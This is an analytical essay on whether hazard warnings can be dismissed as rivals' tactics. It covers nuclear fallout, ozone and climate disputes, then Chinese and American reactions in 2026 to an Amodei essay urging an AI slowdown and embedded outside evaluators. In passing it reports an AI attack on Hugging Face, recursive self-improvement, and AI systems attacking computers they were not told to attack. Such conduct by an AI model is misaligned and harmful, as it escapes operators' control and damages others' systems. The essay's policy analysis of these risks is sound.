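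China immediately saw what the United States gained from the treaty. A broadcast reported in Papers Past's *Nuclear Blackmail* said President Kennedy had explained in his own speech that the treaty would help maintain American nuclear capabilities. On 31 July the Chinese government called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" and proposed that all countries destroy their nuclear weapons instead. The prime minister, Zhou Enlai, sent the proposal to other governments in a letter that Peking Review (1963) printed. Washington had accused Moscow of a propaganda trick in 1958, and Moscow now faced a similar charge from Beijing. The Soviet Government's *A Reply to Peking* (1963) answered it at length.

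Five years earlier, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper had praised the Soviet halt as "a great initiative". At the time, China could expect Soviet help with its own bomb under a 1957 agreement. By the Chinese account, Moscow broke that agreement in June 1959, so by 1963 China was building a bomb alone and the treaty stood in its way. It exploded its first device on 16 October 1964, less than fifteen months after denouncing the treaty. In announcing the test, the government repeated that the treaty was meant to consolidate the three powers' monopoly (Wilson Center, 1964).

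The charge about the monopoly was largely fair, but the fallout was still dangerous. France and China were the two nuclear powers that kept testing in the air, France until 1974 and China until 1980, and their tests added another 31 megatons. By Sakharov's figure, those 31 megatons will harm roughly 200,000 people. China's government could accept this and still object to the treaty, because it argued that the treaty had increased the danger from American nuclear weapons and that the real remedy was to abolish the weapons. That is a claim about priorities, which measurements of fallout could not settle.

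China accepted a much stricter ban when it had less to lose by it. Between 1963 and 1996, its position in the arms race changed much more than the science of fallout did. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China took part from 1994 in negotiations for a treaty against all nuclear tests, including those underground. On 29 July 1996 it carried out a test and issued a statement on nuclear testing, which its ambassador circulated at the Geneva disarmament conference as the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996). Two months later it became the second country to sign the treaty, after the United States.

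### Ozone and the chemical companies

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap and stable gases that companies once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up to the ozone layer and destroy ozone there, which shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation. The United States and some Nordic countries then banned most CFC spray cans, as The Foreign Service Journal (2010) recounts. The Americans wanted the European Community, the largest producer and exporter of CFCs, to do the same.

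American companies had two possible reasons to hope that Europe would limit CFCs too. Without European limits, European companies could keep using cheap CFCs while American ones paid for substitutes. Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019) names this competitive edge as one reason a partial ban would not work. The second reason grew in the 1980s and concerned DuPont, the American company that dominated CFC production. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that international limits offered DuPont and a few other producers new and more profitable chemical markets when CFCs were earning them less.

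The American ban on spray cans was a costly signal when the United States adopted it, because American companies bore the expense without knowing whether anyone would copy them. Having paid, they had a commercial interest in making their competitors pay too. In 1985, a European official could take the ban as proof of sincere concern or as the commercial motive for American pressure on Europe.

Many Europeans in industry and government suspected that DuPont already had substitutes ready and that Washington was using an environmental scare to open markets for them. The European Community did little until 1980, when it cut its use of CFCs in aerosols by 30 percent from the 1976 level. In the first treaty talks, each side wanted rules that would mainly constrain the other. The Americans and their allies proposed a ban on CFC spray cans, which they had mostly given up already. The Europeans rejected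 the plan, according to a timeline in the University of Oregon's *CFCs and Other Ozone Depleting Substances*. They preferred to limit the building of new factories, which suited producers with spare capacity.

European companies were as self-interested as American ones. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, notes that DuPont and the British firm ICI both played an important part in shaping their governments' positions. Those who suspected DuPont were wrong to assume that substitutes were readily available when the treaty was negotiated, but right that the largest producers would benefit from the change.

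In 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply each spring. European sceptics could not easily dismiss the finding as a favour to DuPont, because Britain's government was among the most reluctant to restrict CFCs. The scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the loss, and estimates of the future damage still varied widely.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 anyway, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in a 2001 essay that few observers had thought strong controls possible even while the talks were under way. Firm evidence that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the Antarctic ozone arrived just after the signing. The hole has since stopped growing and slowly begun to recover. Benedick cites research suggesting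 that skin cancer would have increased out of control within decades if the chemicals had kept accumulating at the old rate.

The Europeans could sign without trusting DuPont. The Antarctic findings made the danger harder to deny, and the US Congress was threatening to restrict trade with countries that refused controls. The agreement's terms also helped. An American trade official who led the negotiation of its main article recalled in an oral history published by ADST that the article defined how countries would measure their emissions as well as how far they must cut them. The signatories agreed to meet regularly and revise the terms, so they could begin with modest cuts and tighten them as the evidence improved. Later meetings added more chemicals and set earlier dates for ending production. Developing countries pressed for money and technology, which would spread some of the gains beyond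 the companies that held the patents.

President Reagan became the first head of state to endorse the treaty, and the Senate ratified it unanimously, as Benedick (2005) told a Senate committee. American companies' gain from the treaty probably made the United States more willing to act on the warning, but it also made Europeans doubt it.

### Two plots about the climate

By the late 2000s, climate scientists in many countries had been warning for two decades that carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels was heating the planet. Western governments were pressing China, by then the largest emitter, to limit its emissions. Chinese readers could plausibly suspect two motives, because a limit could have slowed China's industrial growth and Western companies hoped to sell equipment for cleaner energy.

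Several Chinese authors saw Western self-interest behind warnings about climate change. Annie Lab (2023), a fact-checking project at the University of Hong Kong, summarises a study by the sociologist John Chung-En Liu of nationalist books published between 2008 and 2011. The best known is Gou Hongyang's *Low-Carbon Plot* of 2010. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chop and change*, Gou claimed that Western governments and corporations had concocted the theory of man-made warming to protect their way of life at the developing world's expense. Medindia's *Global Warming Viewed by Chinese Climate Skeptics as US Conspiracy* reports a narrower commercial argument by the writer Zhang Musheng, who said that the United States wanted to sell green technology to escape its own economic troubles. He also complained that China made solar panels for foreigners and was left with the pollution.

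The Chinese government let the books circulate without adopting their argument. *A perspective on doubts*, a reply to the sceptics from the environmental website Dialogue Earth, noted that the prime minister, Wen Jiabao, had presented plans for a low-carbon economy to the national legislature in 2010. Liu told The World (2016) that there were almost certainly sceptics among Chinese officials too, but the country's policy did not follow them.

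In November 2012 Donald Trump, then a businessman, wrote on Twitter that the Chinese had created the concept of global warming to make American manufacturing uncompetitive. China's government denied this after his election in 2016. IFLScience noted then that China was still building coal-fired power plants but was installing renewable energy much faster, partly because it expected to profit from the investment.

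Gou and Trump each wrongly accused the other's side of inventing climate change. Von Hippel, writing about fallout, has to correct for carbon dioxide because it dilutes the carbon-14 left by bomb tests. He reports that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air rose 30 percent between 1958 and 2020, and cites the UN's climate panel for the estimate that burning fossil fuels caused about 86 percent of the increase over the most recent decade. Anyone who claims that either country invented the problem would have to explain measurements that laboratories around the world make independently.

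Zhang and Trump had a better case about who might profit. Zhang predicted that America would sell the green technology, but nearly the reverse happened, and China now makes most of the world's solar panels. Chinese manufacturers have gained at American expense, as Trump feared, but by supplying equipment that the warming made useful.

No single piece of evidence seems to have changed minds in Beijing, where official policy never rested on the plot theory. Commercial opportunity probably mattered a great deal, and perhaps so did Xie Zhenhua, who has represented China at almost every climate conference since 2007. According to The Transition Institute 1.5 (2022), a French research centre, his foreign counterparts describe him as firmly convinced that the world must act quickly, and his friendly relations with the American negotiator John Kerry helped the 2021 climate summit make progress. In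 2020 China promised to peak its emissions before 2030 and reach carbon neutrality before 2060.

In the United States the accusation survived, and as president Trump twice withdrew the country from the Paris climate agreement. Suspicion has also persisted among the Chinese public. In *Intersecting nexus of politics and science*, Chen and Ni (2026) studied 2,426 sceptical posts on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and found that online scepticism was growing despite the government's firm commitment to cutting emissions. The posters often framed their doubts around national identity and conflict between countries, much as the plot books had.

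### What the accusations did and did not predict

In all three disputes the accusers had good reason to suspect a motive, and the hazard was real. The Soviet Union would have gained from an American halt in April 1958, and DuPont did gain from the ozone treaty. Even Trump's accusation, the weakest, was against a country that later profited. An observer who knew only that one side suspected the other of tactics would have learned little about the danger.

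These accusations are weak evidence because the accusers changed sides so easily. The United States accused the Soviet Union in 1958, and China did so in 1963. China had praised a halt to testing when the Soviet Union, then its ally, proposed one, but denounced a similar measure when it would have obstructed China's own bomb. If a government will allege a plot whenever heeding a warning would hurt its interests, its allegation is weak evidence of a plot, just as a lab's warning is weak evidence of danger if the lab would have given it whatever its tests had found.

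These three cases can't show that warnings suspected of being tactics are usually true. People remember fallout, ozone and climate partly because the hazards turned out to be real, and they are less likely to remember warnings that came to nothing. The cases do show that a hazard can be real even when the party warning of it has a proven ulterior motive.

The rivals acted without having to be convinced that the warner was honest. The Americans took up test-ban talks while still calling the Soviet offer propaganda, and the Europeans signed the Montreal Protocol even though their suspicions of DuPont were partly justified. They acted because they could check the evidence, because the public or trading partners pressed them, and because the terms let them keep most of what they valued.

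### Why AI is a harder case

The biggest difference between these hazards and the loss of control of AI is how well anyone can measure them.

| Hazard | What governments could measure | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fallout | Radioactive debris in the air; strontium-90 in children's teeth | Which people it would make ill |
| Ozone loss | Ozone over Antarctica; CFCs in the atmosphere | In 1987, how much of the loss CFCs caused |
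| Climate change | Carbon dioxide and temperature | How severe the damage will be, and when |
| Loss of control of AI | Misbehaviour by existing systems, in tests and accidents | Whether a more capable system would escape its operators at all |

Sakharov could calculate the harm from a megaton because physicists knew how many neutrons a bomb released and biologists had some idea of what a dose of radiation does to the body. His answer is within a factor of about two and a half of the range estimated more than sixty years later. AI researchers have no equivalent of the megaton or the radiation dose. The estimates of catastrophe that Gan uses run from 5 percent to 75 percent, and a rival who disputes one of them can't check it by measurement.

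There is some evidence about AI, such as METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. But predicting a system that nobody can shut down from that attack requires a large inference, and current tests are a poor guide to how a stronger system would behave. Fallout was much easier to predict from the evidence, since the next bomb would produce the same kind of debris as the last.

The older hazards also built up slowly enough for governments to learn as they responded. The ozone treaty first required a cut of half, and later meetings made it stricter. Its members could watch the hole to see whether the cuts were working, which is rare because a heeded warning usually leaves no proof that it was right. If an AI system could become uncontrollable within months, as Amodei fears for the internet, governments may not have time to strengthen a first agreement.

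In the fallout and ozone cases, governments also found a way to remove the danger without stopping the activity. The nuclear powers moved their tests underground, which was less convenient but let them keep improving their weapons and hold their place in the arms race. Companies went on selling refrigerators after switching to different gases. AI developers know of no comparable substitute. The ability to plan and act for long periods without supervision would make a system valuable to its owner but could also make it hard to stop.

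## How Chinese commentators have read Western AI warnings

Most of the Chinese commentators who publicly answered Amodei's September essay judged it by what he stood to gain, as Chinese commentators had judged earlier warnings. Chinese readers of American AI warnings in 2026 had far less to measure than American scientists had in 1958, when they could measure Soviet fallout whatever they thought of Khrushchev's motives. Some of the Chinese officials and newspapers that questioned the motives behind such warnings also warned that AI might escape human control.

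### What Amodei asked for

Amodei's essay gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that progress had been drastically faster since the summer because AI had become good at building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which he wanted every frontier company to treat as if its own agents had carried it out.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

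His plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.
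2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify that everyone complied.

Anthropic adopted the evaluators on its own, but the other two steps depend on competitors and governments.

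Besides the ban on selling chips and chipmaking machines to China, Stan reports, Amodei's essay asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, and to act against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his claim that these measures, if carried out well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". He did not want China to speed up while America slowed down, and he described coordinated pacing as a way to buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

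The essay therefore proposes slowing American labs through an agreement among democracies and Chinese labs, at first, through chip controls imposed without an agreement. Suppose American labs are 12 months ahead, the agreement delays them by 6 months, and the chip controls delay Chinese labs by 12. Both sides would be slower, but the American lead would grow to 18 months.

### Four days of replies

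Global Times, a tabloid owned by the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, responded first, on Sunday 13 September. According to ABC Color, which gives the fullest account of the editorial, Global Times claimed that the essay concealed an agenda against China. It said Amodei wanted to "strangle" Chinese development first, widen the gap, and only then negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. It said the chip ban, the campaign against distillation and tighter security around model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) served this agenda. The Straits Times quotes its warning that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development".

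The Cold War comparison had already appeared outside China. In June, the AI news site The Decoder found Cold War logic in an earlier policy essay by Amodei and used the word "playbook" in its headline.

On Monday a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered a question about the calls from Amodei and from Altman and Elon Musk, who had both backed Amodei's essay. In the official English of *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, he said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served no one's interest. A Hong Kong news report, etnet's *中國外交部：散播人工智能威脅敘事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), gives the full Chinese wording, which is closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". A threat narrative could be about dangerous machines or a dangerous China, and Amodei's essay contained both, whereas "fear-mongering"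 makes it sound as though Guo was dismissing the danger of AI.

His answer the next day makes that reading unlikely. According to *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), a Bloomberg reporter had asked him to elaborate and to say how China assessed the risk that somebody would use AI to make biological weapons. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Guo replies that countries must promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI "from getting out of control", and that no country or company can find effective solutions alone. Xinhua's account includes no commitment to slow Chinese development.

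China Daily, a state-owned newspaper published in English, ran its own editorial on Monday. It called the essay and the support from Altman and Musk a "coordinated play" with three aims, which Tom's Hardware quotes: to blunt China's advance, to win favourable policies at home, and to keep investors enthusiastic about American AI. The newspaper compared the proposed coordination to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". It also argued that earlier American curbs had failed, since Chinese companies had built competitive models anyway.

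Stan appears to be mistaken in reporting that China's commerce ministry also attacked the essay, calling it "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. According to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry used those words on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared. It was answering American security agencies, which had accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models on a large scale. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) gives the same date and target. The ministry did make an argument that fits the later dispute, though. It said Washington was tying the interests of individual companies to national security by having security agencies issue the accusation.

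Global Times also interviewed experts. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, saw a contradiction in asking China to cooperate while trying to widen the lead over it. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, pointed to Anthropic's commercial position. Chinese companies release open-source models, which anyone can download and run, and which compete on price and performance with the closed models Anthropic sells.

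Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, described how alarm about AI could benefit an AI company. If people come to see AI as deciding the future of civilisation, the company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than just another technology firm. Governments then take it more seriously, new competitors find it harder to enter the market, and its valuation rises.

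On Wednesday the paper extended its argument to Americans who opposed a slowdown. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Chinese experts who say that Amodei and the politicians who reject a pause both want to preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the paper that no company would slow down. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said.

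Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the Sunday accusing "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their lead in AI to hinder other countries' innovation. He also warned that tools like those of Anthropic and OpenAI put China's critical infrastructure at risk because they could find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking. The passages quoted in The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* do not reply directly to Amodei. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) adds that Chen called for a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

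These newspaper editorials were not statements by Xi Jinping. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, he called for a global effort on AI's development and governance. Euronews (2026) reports that he also urged countries to take up the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. That position suits China, whose companies are strong in open models, but Xi was not accusing Amodei of inventing a danger.

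### An argument with a history

In March 2023 an open letter called on all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. That spring Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, argued that failing to develop the technology would be the greatest insecurity. His company was introducing its own chatbot, so he had a commercial reason to oppose a pause, and the letter's signatories may have had their own reasons to want one.

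Zhou's argument was about the harm of falling behind, and it did not depend on the letter being a trick against China. The letter's terms would have worked poorly as a trick because no Chinese lab had a model as strong as GPT-4 at the time. Chinese labs could have followed the letter and kept training until they caught up.

Chinese commentators had more grounds for suspicion once AI companies began asking Washington for restrictions. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that rivalled leading American ones, and Amodei argued publicly that its success made chip export controls more important. Chinese state-media columnists called such claims the "China AI threat", adapting an older phrase for foreign fears of Chinese power.

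The argument was fully developed by the summer of 2026. On 14 May, Anthropic published a paper describing two possible outcomes of American-Chinese competition by 2028. In the one it preferred, democracies would secure a "commanding lead" by tightening chip controls and disrupting distillation. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) objected that the company should have called for dialogue between the two countries. A commentary from Fudan University on Amodei's June essay noted that he presented his proposals as a matter of public interest and global safety, although they overlapped closely with Anthropic's commercial interests.

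Not every Chinese critic blamed Anthropic. In the China Daily column *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, Wang and Zhang (2026) criticised Washington for demanding that the company cut off all foreign nationals from two of its most advanced models. They wrote that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it took the models offline worldwide. The episode suggests that American security fears do not always serve Anthropic, since the company lost customers.

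In July, *The Global South deserves a say in AI governance* (2026), a commentary from the state news service ECNS, said that China was hardly naive about AI's risks but insisted that safety "must not become a pretext for decoupling", meaning the separation of the two countries' technology industries. Chinese editors therefore already had a general argument to apply when Amodei's essay appeared two months later. That explains how they could answer within a day, and suggests that they spent little time on the new part of the essay, the attack on Hugging Face.

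Some Westerners who follow China had made similar criticisms. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the ChinAI newsletter, says that Anthropic's May paper strategically invoked a state of emergency. It also warns that chip controls may speed up China's effort to build its own high-end chips. Hostility to the United States therefore cannot fully explain the Chinese reading.

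### Does the conclusion follow?

The Chinese argument, at its simplest, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The warning came with measures aimed at China.
2. The warner is ahead, and its proposal would keep it ahead.
3. Therefore the concern about safety is a pretext.

The essay is the best evidence that the measures were aimed at China. Amodei named the country, listed what Washington should withhold from it and predicted that this would widen the American lead. Anthropic had also asked for chip and distillation controls in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot be the reason it first wanted them.

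However, most of Amodei's plan would bind American companies. The evaluators would work inside American labs, and the agreed speed limits would apply only to democratic countries. The plan also would not exclude China permanently. According to ABC News, Amodei wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", though the editorial objected that he would negotiate only after widening the gap. Global Times reported that he mentioned China 12 times, but that is about once every 300 words in an essay that The Business Times puts at 3,800 words.

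The measures also differ in how much they would slow a rival. A chip ban slows even a Chinese lab that trains its own models, while better security around model weights slows only those who meant to steal them. By listing the two together, the editorial treated a defence against theft as an attack on Chinese development.

The claim that the proposal would preserve the American lead is nearly as well supported, because Amodei said it would. In the payoff rule, the controls on China produce the positional gain G, and the agreed slowdown produces the warner's cost k. The American lead grows only if the controls delay Chinese labs more than the agreement delays American ones. With invented delays of 12 months for Chinese labs and 6 for American ones, the lead grows, and on this count the warner would want the plan even if the hazard were low. If the controls delayed Chinese labs by only 3 months,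 the lead would shrink.

But k also includes the later sales of a lab's next product if it slows down, and the ground it loses to any American competitor that refuses to join. The Chinese argument therefore depends on Ma's claim that no company will slow down. If he is right, k is close to zero and Anthropic loses almost nothing by issuing the warning. If American labs accept real delays, the warning looks much more like one that only a worried company would give. Ma offered no evidence for his claim, and outsiders cannot easily check Altman's claim that slowing had hurt OpenAI.

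Global Times also used the size of the American lead as evidence of motive. Qi cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which puts the overall performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. According to the paper, the gap is so small that the Americans are nervous and want everyone else to stop. A nervous leader would have a strong reason to want its rival slowed, but it would also risk more by sincerely offering to slow down, because its lead is small. The figure therefore fits either a self-interested or a sincere warning until it is clear whether the labs slow down.

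The argument is weakest where it concludes from these premises that safety was a pretext. A pretext hides the speaker's real aim, but Amodei stated openly that he wanted America to stay ahead of China. The editorial accused him of a hidden agenda and cited his own published statements as evidence. To show that safety was a pretext, it would have needed evidence that he did not believe in the danger.

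There is a better argument that the warnings are a pretext. If a Chinese system that escaped its operators would endanger Americans too, a frightened company should want Chinese developers to be careful, yet chip controls, as Sinha objected, do not make a rival more afraid of the danger. They may even persuade a government to cut corners to catch up, as the editorial implied when it warned that excluding China would raise the risks. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American research centre, questioned the policy in an Associated Press report that ABC News carried. If Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while it restricts China's access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

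Someone who sincerely fears dangerous AI could still choose the same controls. If he believes he could never verify a Chinese promise to slow down, he has a reason to limit what Chinese labs can build whether or not they agree. He may also fear what the Chinese government would do with an AI system that works perfectly. Amodei expresses both fears in his essay, and a critic can reject his view of China without concluding that his warnings about AI are insincere.

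Amodei called for a slower pace in September, while Chinese models were catching up and his company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes the call look tactical. But he also made it about two weeks after METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which makes it look like a response to new evidence. These events all happened within a few months, so their timing doesn't establish the company's motive.

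Qi's article shows where the argument can lead if its supporters apply it too widely. The experts in it read both a call to slow down and a refusal to slow down as containment. They are right that both camps want America to stay ahead, since both say so. But a reader who draws the same conclusion from opposite statements learns nothing from what Americans say about the danger, much as a rival learns nothing from the warnings of a lab that always warns.

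The Chinese critics made a strong case against Amodei's remedy but barely disputed that the hazard exists. The Global Times did not deny the hazard in its editorial. It said that excluding China would make a loss of control more likely, which assumes that a loss of control is possible.

### Chinese warnings about the same danger

On the Monday when China Daily attacked the essay, a Chinese standards body published version 3.0 of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide to classifying AI risks and responding to them. The body prepared it under the guidance of the national internet regulator. The Business Times reports that the framework described AI as showing a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, the development that had alarmed Amodei, and said that the possibility of AI outrunning human anticipation and control "demands attention and vigilance". The passage was probably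 not written in response to Amodei, since a technical document of this kind takes months to draft.

Senior officials had spoken in similar terms before. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries could produce a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects these and other statements. MIRI is an American group that wants governments to agree to halt the most advanced AI work, and it looked for encouraging examples, so its list cannot show how typical such statements are.

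A July edition of the MIRI collection includes the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's foreign ministry issued in October 2023. The initiative supports an international institution to govern AI, set up through the United Nations. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. Neither text commits anyone to slow down. Still, both predate the quarrel over Amodei's essay by almost three years, so China cannot have adopted them to strengthen its position in it.

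Among Chinese scientists, Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has been one of the clearest in endorsing these warnings. In 2023 he signed the same statement on extinction risk as Amodei and Altman. That July he told the UN Security Council that AI could endanger humanity because people had not found ways to protect themselves from AI that exploits their weaknesses. Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, has joined Western researchers in several joint statements on catastrophic risk. One, written in Beijing in March 2024, proposed red lines that included AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval.

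These scientists also have an institution, the China AI Safety and Development Association. A group of Chinese universities, laboratories and state research bodies presented it at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It can represent a network of Chinese experts in talks with foreign institutes. The word "development" in its name reflects the official view that China should pursue safety and growth together, so the association is unlikely to advocate a pause.

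Some of the people state media quoted against Amodei hold mixed views. Liu, who explained how alarm raises a company's valuation, also told Global Times that people should take the long-term risks seriously. China Daily's editorial ended by urging China and the United States to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and mentioned the planned talks between the two governments as an opportunity. Cai Cuihong, an international relations scholar at Fudan University, made the case for cooperation at more length in the same newspaper. *Shared safety responsibility* argues that the two countries share responsibility for guardrails because AI races and AI risks have become intertwined.

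Chen's essay is also a hazard warning, and his critics could apply the same test to it. A minister in charge of counterintelligence gains influence and money if the country fears foreign AI, whatever the real danger. Chinese companies can gain too. The Business Times reported that shares in the security firms Sinovatio and Topsec rose by as much as 10 and 8 percent on the day after the new framework appeared, extending a rally that had begun several days earlier. Readers who applied Global Times's reasoning about Anthropic would discount Chen's warning, but they would be unwise to dismiss it, because AI systems have attacked computers that nobody told them to attack.

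### Chinese doubts about AI itself

A smaller group doubts that AI is as powerful as either side claims. Li Yong, a trade researcher whom Qi quotes, called the slowdown proposal a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. If he is right, Amodei is exaggerating AI's abilities as well as its dangers, and Chinese companies have less to fear from being a little behind.

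Other doubts are scientific and predate the dispute. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, has for years contrasted the intelligence of a parrot, which repeats what it has heard many times, with that of a crow, which can work out how to get a nut from under a car's wheels by watching the traffic. He thinks most current AI resembles the parrot and that researchers should build something more like the crow. He leads a rival research program and would benefit if the government moved money away from large language models. His argument is also about how to reach general intelligence, and a system that only repeats what it has learned could still do damage if it had access to a computer network.

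Li's scepticism conflicts with Chen's essay more than with other criticism of Amodei. Chen called the hacking abilities of American models a risk to national infrastructure, so he must think the companies' claims are at least partly true. State media published both arguments in the same week because both reflect badly on the American companies, although they imply opposite things about how dangerous the models are.

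### Who speaks for China

The replies came from people with very different authority, and foreign reports often merged them into a single answer from "Beijing".

| Voice | Who | On the American motive | On the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| State media | Global Times editorial | A hidden plan to contain China | Excluding China makes loss of control more likely |
| State media | China Daily editorial | Three self-serving aims | The two countries should manage it together |
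| Officials | Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry | Warned against "threat narratives" | Strengthen safeguards against loss of control |
| Officials | Chen Yixin, state security | The United States uses its lead to hinder others | Foreign AI threatens infrastructure and political security |
| Scholars | Xiao Qian, Tsinghua University | Protecting Anthropic from cheaper competitors | Not addressed in her quoted remarks |
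| Scholars | Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Not his subject in 2023 | A possible threat to human survival |
| Company heads | Zhou Hongyi, 360 | Did not depend on a motive | Failing to develop AI is the greater danger |

The spokesman and the minister can speak for the government, although a short answer at a press briefing can be interpreted in more than one way. A Global Times editorial shows what the party lets its most combative newspaper print, but it isn't a decision by the leadership. A professor quoted in the paper speaks for himself, but an editor chose him and selected his quotes.

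The heads of the leading Chinese AI developers were largely missing from the coverage. Global Times relied mostly on telecoms commentators, trade researchers and academics instead. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had the most to lose from tighter chip controls, and their engineers are among the few people in China who could say from experience whether AI had begun to speed up its own development.

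Very little is known about what these people think in private. Chinese newspapers and universities answer to the party, so a researcher who found Amodei's warning convincing would have good reason not to tell Global Times, as would an official who thought the safety framework was pointless. Public statements are therefore weak evidence of private views, and so is silence, which could mean agreement, caution or indifference.

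Official rules are slightly better evidence of what the government believes than official statements are, because companies have to obey them. Euronews notes that Chinese AI models must pass government safety and content reviews before release, though the rules do not cover changes that developers make afterwards. The requirement shows that the government will delay a product over what it might generate. If regulators held back a leading Chinese model because it might escape its operators' control, while American labs were still releasing theirs, that would be much stronger evidence of how they privately view the danger than any editorial.

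## The same accusation in Washington and between companies

On 14 September 2026, the day China's foreign ministry answered Amodei's essay, Donald Trump attacked the calls for a slowdown. According to Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*, he wrote on Truth Social that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". Chinese critics had objected mainly to the essay's chip controls, which would slow Chinese labs, while Trump objected to limits on American labs. Amodei had proposed both, and his critics in Beijing and Washington disagreed about which country his plan would help.

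### The hoax and the Trojan horse

Trump's post is about who benefits from the opposition to AI. He did not say that China had started it, and he gave no evidence that it had. RedState's *Trump* (2026), a conservative commentary, goes further and asks whether China is using AI's critics for propaganda, as the writer thinks it did during the pandemic. Its only evidence is that comparison. A country or company can profit from a warning it had nothing to do with, as DuPont did after British scientists discovered the ozone hole.

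In another post, quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. That question counts against his conclusion. In the payoff rule, a company that asks for ruinous regulation faces a very large cost k, which it would be unlikely to accept for a danger it had made up. A hoax makes sense only if the companies expect the regulation to help them.

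Vice President JD Vance suspected this. He told reporters that the companies' begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation*, but he did not name a company or say what any of them would gain. He had made the argument more clearly at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where he said that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Unlike Trump, Vance accepted that AI carries risks.

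The accusers have interests too. The New Republic reports that Trump's financial disclosures for 2026 show millions of dollars in purchases of shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies with AI projects. If Amodei's stake in Anthropic is a reason to discount his warning, these purchases are a reason to discount Trump's denial.

### What investigators found about Chinese influence

Chinese operators have tried to turn Americans against data centres. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to people in China, and it set out the evidence in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Operators in the first group wrote their prompts in Chinese, hid their location, and asked for English comments in the voice of ordinary Americans. They also had ChatGPT use genuine local reporting about electricity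 prices to make comic strips that blamed data centres for household bills. Accounts on X that looked fake then posted the results. The operators also had ChatGPT edit their internal work reports, and OpenAI concluded that they probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients.

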